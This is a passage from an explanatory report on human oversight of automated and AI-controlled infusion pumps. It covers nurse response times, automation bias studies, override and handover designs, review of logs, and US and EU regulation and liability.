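- freedom from penalty for a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong.

Several earlier examples lacked one of these. The bleeding patient's blood pressure stayed normal while the controller kept raising the dose, so nobody had a reason to notice. The Alaris restart key does not work while the patient's readings stay low, which limits access. Freedom from penalty is easy to overlook because it depends on the hospital, not the pump. If managers question every nurse who switches off automatic control but none who leave it running, nurses will learn to leave it running.

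### A time budget for responding

FDA advises makers to consider users' reaction time. The example below adds up the time each step takes after a pump wrongly pauses an infusion and sounds an alarm. The times are illustrative.

| Step | Nurse at the bedside | Nurse with another patient |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 5 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Reach the pump | 5 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Understand what happened | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
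| Restart the infusion | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Total | 45 seconds | 3 minutes 15 seconds |

Norepinephrine no longer supports blood pressure within one to two minutes of the infusion stopping, so the nurse at the bedside restarts it in time. The nurse away from the bedside restarts it at least a minute too late, and the patient's blood pressure then takes more time to recover. The same delay hardly matters with heparin, because more than 97% of the drug is still in the blood, and 63% would remain even after an hour.

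The slower response is not extreme, since about 8% of the alarms in Yu and colleagues' pump logs took even longer to resolve. The average response time can also be misleading. If the nurse is at the bedside for nine pauses out of ten, the average in this example is 60 seconds, which seems acceptable for norepinephrine, but the patient in the tenth pause still goes without the drug's support.

Designers can help staff respond faster or give them more time to respond. Stating the reason for the alarm in its message might save half a minute. Keeping the infusion running at a recent reliable rate, as in the fallback modes described earlier, usually gains much more time.

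The FDA notes that some errors with automation appear only in realistic use. It therefore recommends that manufacturers who run clinical studies collect data on how users respond when faults occur and fallback modes start. These data could replace the invented times in the table.

### Automation bias

A clinician with automation bias believes the system's output without checking it, so they may see no reason to override a wrong dose even when they have plenty of time.

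*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors correct a wrong AI output when they can see the results of their own decisions. In two online experiments, with 105 and 118 doctors, each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

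The labels were wrong because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| AI label | Effective drug: patients treated | Effective drug: rating (correct answer 50) | Useless drug: patients treated | Useless drug: rating (correct answer 0) |
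|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 78% | 67.6 |
| Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 37% | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive, which would mean about five fewer recoveries. Doctors who considered the AI reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than the others did.

The doctors had only the label and the outcomes to go on, so some deference was reasonable, especially at the start. They had identified themselves as doctors on a recruitment website. Vinas and colleagues didn't include a group who saw the same labels from a human colleague, so the experiments show that a label has influence, but not that an AI label has more influence than any other. Even so, the doctors' ratings after 60 patients should have been closer to the evidence. Learning from outcomes is even harder when a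 controller chooses every dose, because staff rarely see how the patient would have done on a different one.

Results were more encouraging in the simulated ward run by Festor and colleagues, where doctors stopped most of the unsafe doses, though these were extreme. The companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports 93% agreement with the researchers' safe and unsafe ratings in a pilot with other doctors.

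Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the 38 doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, which suggests that they noticed something odd. They did not look more at the AI's explanation, the monitor, the chart or the mannequin. They had just assessed the patient, so they may have felt no need to look again. In practice, though, a strange dose may come from a slipped sensor, and a clinician who rejects the dose without checking the sensor leaves the problem unfixed.

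Experience reduces the bias toward accepting an AI's suggestions but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Reading an image differs from setting a dose, so these figures don't predict how often a nurse would accept a wrong infusion rate. The radiologists had also seen only ten correct suggestions before any errors could appear, whereas an infusion controller might work well for months before it fails.

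Users defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. A nurse can recalculate an insulin rate from a protocol in a minute or two, but can't do the same for a vasopressor dose from a learned model.

Clinicians can also trust a system too little. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes "algorithmic aversion", in which people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it performs better than humans. A nurse who has seen one needless pause may therefore override the next one even if it is correct. Training that only urges scepticism could make this worse. Staff need to know which situations the system handles badly, such as a blood sample from a line carrying glucose.

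### Less attention, awareness and practice

FDA's guidance describes three other effects of automation on users. Complacency means monitoring the technology less often or less carefully because the user is more confident in its accuracy. Loss of situational awareness means being less aware of the patient's or device's state because the device has automated decisions and actions. Skill degradation is a decline in the ability to make and carry out decisions, which can develop when automation consistently makes clinical choices.

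These effects cause different failures at the bedside. A complacent nurse doesn't look at the pump. A nurse who has lost awareness looks at it but doesn't realise that the dose has tripled since lunch. A nurse whose skills have declined understands the problem but is slow to find the right dose by hand.

In the SAM interviews, staff described how these changes might begin. Sujan and colleagues report that one intensive care nurse thought an automatic pump "would probably only free up seconds", because nurses check pumps while they assess the patient. If so, automation would save little work and remove a regular reason to look at the patient. Another member of staff feared that colleagues would see a machine working and assume all was well. Staff also recalled colleagues losing skills after earlier systems were introduced, and worried that they might be unable to take over if an automatic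 pump failed.

These are opinions about a pump that nobody in the study had used, so they can't show how large the effects would be, but they are consistent with experience in other industries. Sujan and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, in which she observed that automation leaves people responsible for exceptional cases but gives them less practice in handling them. When a unit automates norepinephrine, its nurses lose the practice of adjusting it by hand, and a nurse's next manual adjustment may come when the controller has failed and the patient is collapsing.

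Regular periods of manual control would maintain skills, but in the vasopressor trials patients spent less time in the target range under manual control. Practice on a simulator avoids that problem. It can also include failures that a nurse may never have seen on a real patient, such as a controller that withdraws the drug because the pressure sensor has slipped.

### Handing over control

The SAM project asks when the pump should hand over to a clinician, which clinician it should hand over to, what it should hand over, and how.

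In the earlier example, the controller may raise norepinephrine to 0.25 micrograms per kg per minute and must then alert a nurse. If it sent the alert at 0.20 instead, it could keep raising the dose while the nurse was on the way. It would also send more alerts, some of them for patients who would have settled on their own.

The right person to call depends on the problem. A nurse can check the sensor and the tubing but may not have the authority to allow a dose above 0.25. A call about a lost signal should therefore go to the nurse, and a call about the upper limit should also go to a doctor who can change it.

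FDA's list of what the device should communicate covers most of the information to hand over, including the drug already given and the reason for the switch. The display should show the most urgent item first, such as a fast-rising dose masked by a steady blood pressure.

The way control is handed over can affect whether anyone takes it. If an alarm sounds across a ward, each nurse may assume that a colleague has responded. A safer design would require one person to accept control, and would keep a reasonable rate running until someone does. FDA also warns of mode confusion, when the user doesn't know which mode the device is in. After a handover, the screen must clearly show whether the nurse or the controller now sets the dose. Otherwise, a needed change may be missed because the nurse expects the controller to make it while the controller is set to wait for the nurse.

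The project also raises a harder case, in which the pump asks permission to depart from a clinical guideline and nobody answers. A staff member at the hospital described a similar problem to Sujan and colleagues. The patient's insulin regime has a maximum rate of 4 mL an hour, the pump has reached it, and after 15 minutes the glucose is still 25 mmol per litre (about 450 mg/dL). Should the pump go to 6, 8 or 12 mL an hour, and when should it alert someone that the treatment isn't working?

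Raising the rate without a reply means treating silence as consent to a dose the guideline no longer supports. Waiting may leave the patient with too little of the drug, but it is usually better for insulin. Fifteen minutes is a short time for glucose to respond, and glucose may be high because of a blocked line or a wrongly prepared syringe, which a higher rate would not correct. The pump should stay at 4 and call a second person if the first doesn't respond.

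A patient on the maximum dose of norepinephrine whose pressure is still falling can't wait as long. The doctor could approve an emergency step in advance, such as raising the dose to as much as 0.35 for ten minutes while the pump alerts the whole team. If nobody answers, the pump follows a decision a person has already made for this patient. The doctor still has to choose the limit before knowing what the emergency will be, so the step should be small and brief.

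### Designs for an override

Sujan and colleagues found that intensive care staff strongly saw themselves as autonomous practitioners. Nurses often spend a whole shift with one patient and feel responsible for that patient's treatment. Staff said that a manual override would help them feel in control and could prevent confusion. But some override designs can make staff feel in control without giving them much real control.

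Except where the text below cites a study, this comparison rests on how the designs work.

| Override design | Error it reduces | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|
| One press | Delay in an emergency | Confirming a mistake by reflex |
| A stated reason | Overriding without thought | Delay; a false reason chosen to clear the screen |
| A second clinician | One person's slip or poor judgement | Delay; two people sharing the same mistake |
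| A time limit | Forgetting that protection is off | Automatic control returning at a bad moment |
| A block on further increases | A second, larger error after the first override | Too little drug if the patient gets worse |

**A one-press override** suits a vasopressor when the patient's blood pressure is collapsing. Its weakness is that staff who press a key many times a day soon do it automatically. In the pump data described earlier, clinicians overrode more than nine in ten soft-limit warnings. Putting a specific prompt on the key, such as "ten times the current dose", would make a slip easier to see without adding a second press.

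Asking for a reason for an override gives the clinician a moment to reconsider and gives reviewers a record of why it happened. It is a poor design for the first minute of an emergency because it delays the dose. The pump could instead accept the dose at once and ask for the reason ten minutes later, but that would be too late to prevent a slip.

Festor and colleagues' simulation provides some evidence on **second opinions**. Junior doctors asked for one in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. Juniors stopped 79% of the unsafe doses by themselves, and the figure rises to 94% if we also count cases in which they asked for help. For seniors, it rises from 83% to 91%. These increases assume that the second doctor would have rejected the dose, which the experiment didn't test, and the overall increase was not statistically significant. A second person can also make things worse, as when the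 scripted nurse persuaded two junior doctors to accept unsafe doses.

A second clinician helps most when they check the facts independently, because two people who read the same wrong concentration will agree on a wrong dose. Requiring a second approval lets the pump block an override until another clinician is free, which is usually a poor choice for a vasopressor.

**A time limit** on an override addresses the danger that a nurse disables the automatic pause for one patient and the next nurse doesn't know. But it is hazardous for automatic control to simply return when the limit expires. If a nurse takes manual control of norepinephrine because the pressure sensor reads too high, and the override ends after 30 minutes with the sensor still wrong, the controller would start withdrawing the drug. The pump should instead alert the nurse shortly before the limit and continue the manual dose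 until somebody decides whether to resume automatic control. An automatic opioid pause can be restored by default, because doing so does less harm.

**A block on further increases** lets the dose the clinician insisted on run, but requires a new decision for anything higher. It would help if a nurse overrode a warning for 2.5 micrograms of fentanyl per kg per hour and later typed 25 by mistake. A nurse could also apply the block to a controller, which could then lower an opioid or insulin dose but not raise it. With a vasopressor, a nurse who suspects a falsely high pressure reading needs the opposite, an override that stops the controller from lowering the dose. Using the same version for every drug would therefore block changes in the wrong direction for some of them.

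### Logs and the people who review them

The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices keep a log of system variables, mode switches, the number of clinician interventions, everything the user enters, and any other information investigators would need to find the cause of a failure. A hospital could use such a log to compare the dose before and after each override with what happened to the patient.

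People need to review the log regularly, as well as after an accident. Giuliano, in *From Bedside to Design Bench*, recommends formal teams of nurses, pharmacists and biomedical engineers to examine infusion practice, drug libraries and device performance. She also suggests using alarm logs to find frequent alarms that have little value, and adjusting thresholds for each clinical area. She is writing about alarms, but reviewing overrides requires the same mix of knowledge. A nurse can explain why someone bypassed a warning, a pharmacist can judge whether the dose was plausible, and an engineer can find a faulty sensor.

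The team should also include a doctor who prescribes drugs and sometimes operates the pump. The English hospital's procedures had not covered this role before its fentanyl overdoses.

An override log records only the cases in which somebody objected, so it misses unsafe doses that everyone accepted. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of the automatic dose changes that staff accepted, and every case in which a patient deteriorated under automatic control.

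Some of Sujan and colleagues' interviewees thought that complete electronic records would make investigations less dependent on memory, but others worried about how investigators would use them. A pump's log can show when an alarm sounded and when the nurse pressed a key, but not that the nurse was holding another patient's airway open in between. Reviewers should therefore not rely on the log alone, and should interview staff soon after the event. They should also keep these routine reviews separate from discipline, or staff will start choosing whichever override reason seems least likely to get them blamed.

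Interviewees also expected investigations to need help from AI experts and the manufacturer. They thought a manufacturer might delay an inquiry to protect its reputation, and a technology developer said that the value of training data could make sharing difficult. Hospitals should therefore agree with the manufacturer on access to the logs when they buy the pump, before any incident occurs.

### Does the human mainly absorb the blame?

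Critics of human oversight argue that it often protects the maker more than the patient. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The maker of an infusion system could build a controller that acts faster than anyone can check and include an override button. After an accident, the maker could point out that the nurse never pressed it.

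Staff in the SAM interviews expected something similar. One believed the clinician would ultimately be responsible for safe care, and a technology developer thought clinicians would bear that responsibility almost by default unless they could prove otherwise. A nurse imagined a patient dying because the pump had stopped giving noradrenaline, and asked, "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?"

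Sujan and colleagues also discuss a 2018 accident in which a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. The software had failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver was using a phone. Some accounts name the driver's over-reliance on the automation as a contributing factor. Others object that this focuses too much on one person and too little on the wider system, which gave the driver a long, passive monitoring task of a kind that people do badly.

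Doctors in the simulated ward stopped most of the unsafe doses, all of which would have gone through without them. This supports the view that human oversight prevents harm. But the doctors had no time pressure and were asked directly about each dose, so the result is much weaker evidence about oversight by a nurse who has to notice a controller's error while caring for other patients.

Another reply is that clinicians should stay answerable because they know the patient and can act on information the software lacks. This is a good reason to give them authority, but it justifies blaming them only when they had the time, information and access to use that authority. A doctor who reads a clear warning of a tenfold overdose and dismisses it without checking bears real responsibility. A nurse who was in another room when the pump stopped bears less, even though both had a formal right to intervene.

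The objection is therefore strongest where the override could not have worked, and a time budget can help investigators identify those cases. In the nurse's noradrenaline example, they should establish when the alarm sounded, how long the nurse needed to reach and restart the pump, and how quickly the drug's effect faded. If the nurse needed three minutes and the patient had two, investigators should turn to whoever decided that the pump would stop the drug until someone responded.

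## Regulation and responsibility

The manufacturer usually decides what a pump does when nobody responds, and it needs a regulator's permission to sell the pump. In the United States, the FDA regulates infusion pumps as medical devices. Software that is separate from the pump and only gives advice may not count as a device, in which case hospitals can start using it without FDA review.

### When US law treats dosing software as a device

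Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency applies the exclusion. A software function qualifies only if its maker intends it to meet all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a patient monitor.
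2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion bears most directly on whether a clinician is in a position to disagree with the software. To meet it, FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and explain in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data. In one of FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases but still fails this criterion, partly because the doctor can't tell which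 variables most influenced the recommendation.

Such information makes a review possible, but clinicians may not use it, as Nagendran and colleagues' experiment with AI explanations suggests.

The first criterion depends on the frequency of measurement. FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information and repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, but it acknowledges a continuum between the two. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids can fall outside the device definition, but software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings cannot, even if it takes the readings from the patient's record.

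| Response | Can it fall outside the device definition? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Sometimes | It can meet all four criteria if the decision is not urgent and the data are not a pattern or signal |
| Require confirmation | Very unlikely | Holding a setting controls the pump, which goes beyond a recommendation |
| Refuse | No | It replaces the clinician's judgement |
| Pause | No | It acts on the patient without a clinician's decision |
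| Adjust | No | It chooses and delivers the dose |

FDA's guidance on decision support does not discuss these five responses, so their classification in the table is based on the wording of the criteria. The last row is the most certain, because FDA treats systems that adjust a drug based on a sensor reading as devices in its separate guidance on closed-loop control.

The insulin calculators described earlier are harder to classify. They only advise, and a nurse can check the arithmetic against the protocol. But they give one specific rate and may use a series of glucose readings. FDA also says a calculator supports time-critical decisions if it helps people with diabetes choose a mealtime insulin dose. Intravenous insulin acts faster, so a US calculator for it would probably be a device too.

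### Urgent decisions after the 2026 revision

FDA replaced its 2022 decision-support guidance on January 6, 2026, and made a small correction to the new version on January 29. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The law firm concludes that the new guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

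JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* gives more weight to FDA's removal of automation and urgency from its explanation of the third criterion, which covers what counts as supporting or providing a recommendation. The article concludes that clinicians could use software in more ways without it qualifying as a device.

The deletion changes little for urgent infusions, because FDA still considers both factors under the fourth criterion. FDA says that software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet that criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It also says that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

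A program that recommends a norepinephrine dose from continuous blood pressure readings therefore fails the first and fourth criteria, even if a nurse has to approve every change. Its maker could remove the link to the monitor and ask the nurse to type in the pressure, but the program would still fail the fourth criterion because the decision is urgent. This is a good result, because otherwise makers would have an incentive to base urgent advice on less information.

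The 2026 guidance relaxes the rules for software that gives a single recommendation, such as a program that recommends a specific antibiotic. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. This exception could cover a pharmacist's planning tool, but not software for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing.

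### Closed-loop devices and algorithms that change

FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices is not binding, so manufacturers may handle dose limits, alarms and fallback modes differently if their approach satisfies the law. They must still show FDA that the device is acceptably safe and effective, which would be harder if they ignored the guidance without a good alternative.

Some related rules are binding, such as FDA's revised quality regulation, which took effect on February 2, 2026. It incorporates ISO 13485, the international standard for how device makers manage quality.

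The closed-loop guidance leaves machine learning for makers to discuss with FDA, but the agency has since addressed the fact that a maker may want to retrain an algorithm after the device is on sale. In 2022 Congress allowed FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends, how the maker will test them and what effects they may have. The maker can then make those changes without a new application. FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In January 2025 it issued broader draft guidance on managing these devices throughout their use.

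A plan for a vasopressor controller might allow the maker to retrain the model on new patients while the maximum dose and the rate of change stay the same. Switching the device from advising to pausing the drug would change its role in treatment and would probably need a new application. Staff need to know about permitted changes too, because these can affect how well clinicians judge the system. A nurse who has learned that the controller reacts too slowly after surgery may keep correcting for this after an update has fixed it.

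### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law addresses override more directly. Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a copy of the text as amended to July 27, 2026, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

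The law qualifies these powers with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". This probably allows an AI system to refuse an absurd dose, such as the Bogotá entry of 280 micrograms of noradrenaline per kg per minute. Refusing a dose of 0.9 with no way for a doctor to override the refusal would be much harder to defend. The Alaris pump's inactive restart key would raise the same question if an AI system controlled it.

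The power to reverse an output also has a physical limit, since nobody can take back a drug that the pump has already delivered.

Article 14 gives these powers to the people the hospital assigns to oversight, who may not be at the bedside. A hospital could assign a doctor who watches several units from a control room. If the nurse beside the patient cannot take control of the pump, a dose change needed within a minute may have to wait for a phone call.

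### Is a "stop" control safe for a vasopressor?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a way to halt the AI system in a safe state, which is different from stopping the drug. Suppose a nurse thinks the pressure sensor is reading too high and wants the controller to stop reducing the norepinephrine. If the "stop" button also stops the pump, the patient loses the rest of the drug, which is what the nurse was trying to prevent. Such a button would halt the AI system but would not meet the safe-state requirement, because zero norepinephrine is not safe for this patient.

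A vasopressor pump should therefore have two separate controls. One ends automatic dosing and keeps a recent reliable rate running, as in the fallback modes described earlier. The other stops the drug. Staff still need this second control in case the syringe contains the wrong drug or the line has slipped out of the vein. The labels should say "stop automatic control" and "stop infusion", because a nurse in a hurry could take a plain "stop" to mean either.

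For an opioid, one button could do both with much less risk. Article 14 allows this difference because it requires a safe state without defining one, but the maker then has to work out what is safe for each drug.

### When Article 14 will apply to infusion pumps

The requirement does not yet apply to medical devices. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The earlier date was August 2, 2027, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, but the European Parliament and Council postponed it by amending the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of July 8, 2026.

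Some pumps will still fall outside Article 14. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. An ordinary hard limit is not AI under the Act, and a simple controller that follows an engineer's rule may not be either. The vasopressor controllers with the best trial evidence could therefore be exempt from a requirement that applies to a learned controller with no bedside trials. Medical device law would still apply to both.

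The July amendments also narrow the definition of "safety component", one of the two routes by which AI in a medical device becomes high-risk. According to the European Parliament and Council, the maker must intend the AI to prevent or reduce risks to health or property, and AI meant only for convenience, automation or performance does not count. Software that pauses an opioid when breathing slows clearly has a safety function. A blood pressure controller could still be high-risk even if its maker says it only automates a task, because AI that is itself a medical device can qualify by the other route.

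More changes are possible before 2028. The same amendments allow the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, a separate proposal would go further by moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements apply only if the Commission specifically applies them.

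Lawmakers did not make that move in the July amendments. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, a statement from the association of bodies that assess medical devices in Europe, confirms that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices. But the proposal is still under consideration as part of a wider reform of device law. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, says the European Parliament's health committee has backed removing duplicate AI requirements for medical devices. The committee also wants hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. Its position is not law, so makers designing a pump for 2028 don't yet know whether Article 14 will bind them directly.

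### Protecting clinicians who override

Even if the law requires an override button, a hospital could still punish a nurse for using it. The *Right to Override Act*, which Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate on October 9, 2025, would address this problem. It would require employers to let health professionals override an AI output "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient.

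The employer could not dismiss, demote, discipline or otherwise disadvantage someone for such an override. Penalties for retaliation could reach $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations. The hospital would also have to train staff on when and how to override the AI, and set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers to review its AI policies every quarter.

The bill defines the software broadly, covering algorithms based on clinical guidelines as well as those trained on data, provided they support decisions and produce an output such as a recommendation or prediction. An insulin calculator would qualify. A controller that doses without a clinician's approval less clearly "supports decision-making", though the bill counts a "decision" among the possible outputs. If it is covered, a hospital that buys a pump with no quick override could break the law because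 of the maker's design, since the bill's duties fall on the employer.

The bill would also bar hospitals from sharing data on how often a particular nurse or doctor departs from the software's advice. Hospitals could still review how the software performs, which is the purpose of the override reviews described earlier. The restriction has an exception for malpractice cases, so a patient's lawyer could use the record of an override against the clinician in court.

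As of late August 2026, LegiScan's tracking page, *Right to Override Act* (2025), showed no action on the U.S. Senate bill since the day it was introduced and sent to committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. It contains a non-preemption section, which suggests that states could adopt stronger protections.

### Who may be liable

No court appears to have ruled on an injury caused by an AI system that controlled a hospital infusion, which is unsurprising because few hospitals appear to use such systems. US courts would have to start from ordinary law. Malpractice law requires clinicians to act with reasonable professional care. A hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, and also for its own, such as training staff badly. Under product liability law, the maker can be liable for selling a defective design or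 failing to give adequate warnings.

A clinician who overrides an AI system is not negligent merely because the system turned out to be right. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) argues that current law generally protects doctors who follow the standard of care, even when they reject AI advice that would have been better. This could change if following such advice becomes the standard. A doctor who chose a higher blood pressure target for a recorded reason is therefore in a strong position, but a nurse who confirmed a tenfold dosing error is not, because the dose was wrong by any standard and the pump's log shows a warning. The nurse's lawyers might still point to the number of useless warnings the hospital's limits had produced that week.

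If a clinician follows a system that was wrong, the software's advice is unlikely to excuse a dose that a reasonable doctor would have recognised as dangerous. Courts have also often held that the maker of a drug or device fulfils its duty to warn by informing the doctor, which tends to leave the doctor responsible for using the product properly. That reasoning suits a pump that only advises, but not a controller that changes the dose hundreds of times in two hours, because the doctor decides none of those doses. A claim involving such a controller would more naturally concern who set the target, who was supposed to be watching, and whether the controller's design was safe.

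An injured patient may find it hard to sue the maker, depending on how FDA authorized the device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law safety claims over devices that have gone through premarket approval, FDA's most demanding review, though claims that the maker broke FDA's requirements can survive. SEDASYS went through this review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims over a device that FDA cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one, which is how most infusion pumps reach the market. A high-risk controller that gets the stricter review could therefore leave an injured patient with fewer claims against its maker and more reason to sue the doctor and the hospital.

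The case against the clinician is weakest when the system pauses a drug and locks the clinician out. A nurse who immediately tried to restart norepinephrine but couldn't has acted as a careful nurse would, although lawyers may ask why nobody connected a second pump. The hospital may be liable if it enabled automatic pauses for a drug that patients can't do without, or if it kept no spare pump nearby.

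The maker faces the hardest questions. In many US states, a patient who claims that a design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. For a vasopressor, an obvious alternative is to hold a recent reliable rate and call for help. The patient's lawyers could also cite FDA's advice not to obstruct a user who is taking over, which a court could treat as evidence of what a careful maker would have considered. The maker might reply that the hospital chose the settings, so the record of who enabled the pause, and for which drugs, could decide the case.

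In Europe, a new Product Liability Directive will make some of these claims easier. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software as a product. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts will also be able to order a maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the pump's logs and the tests used to justify stopping the drug.
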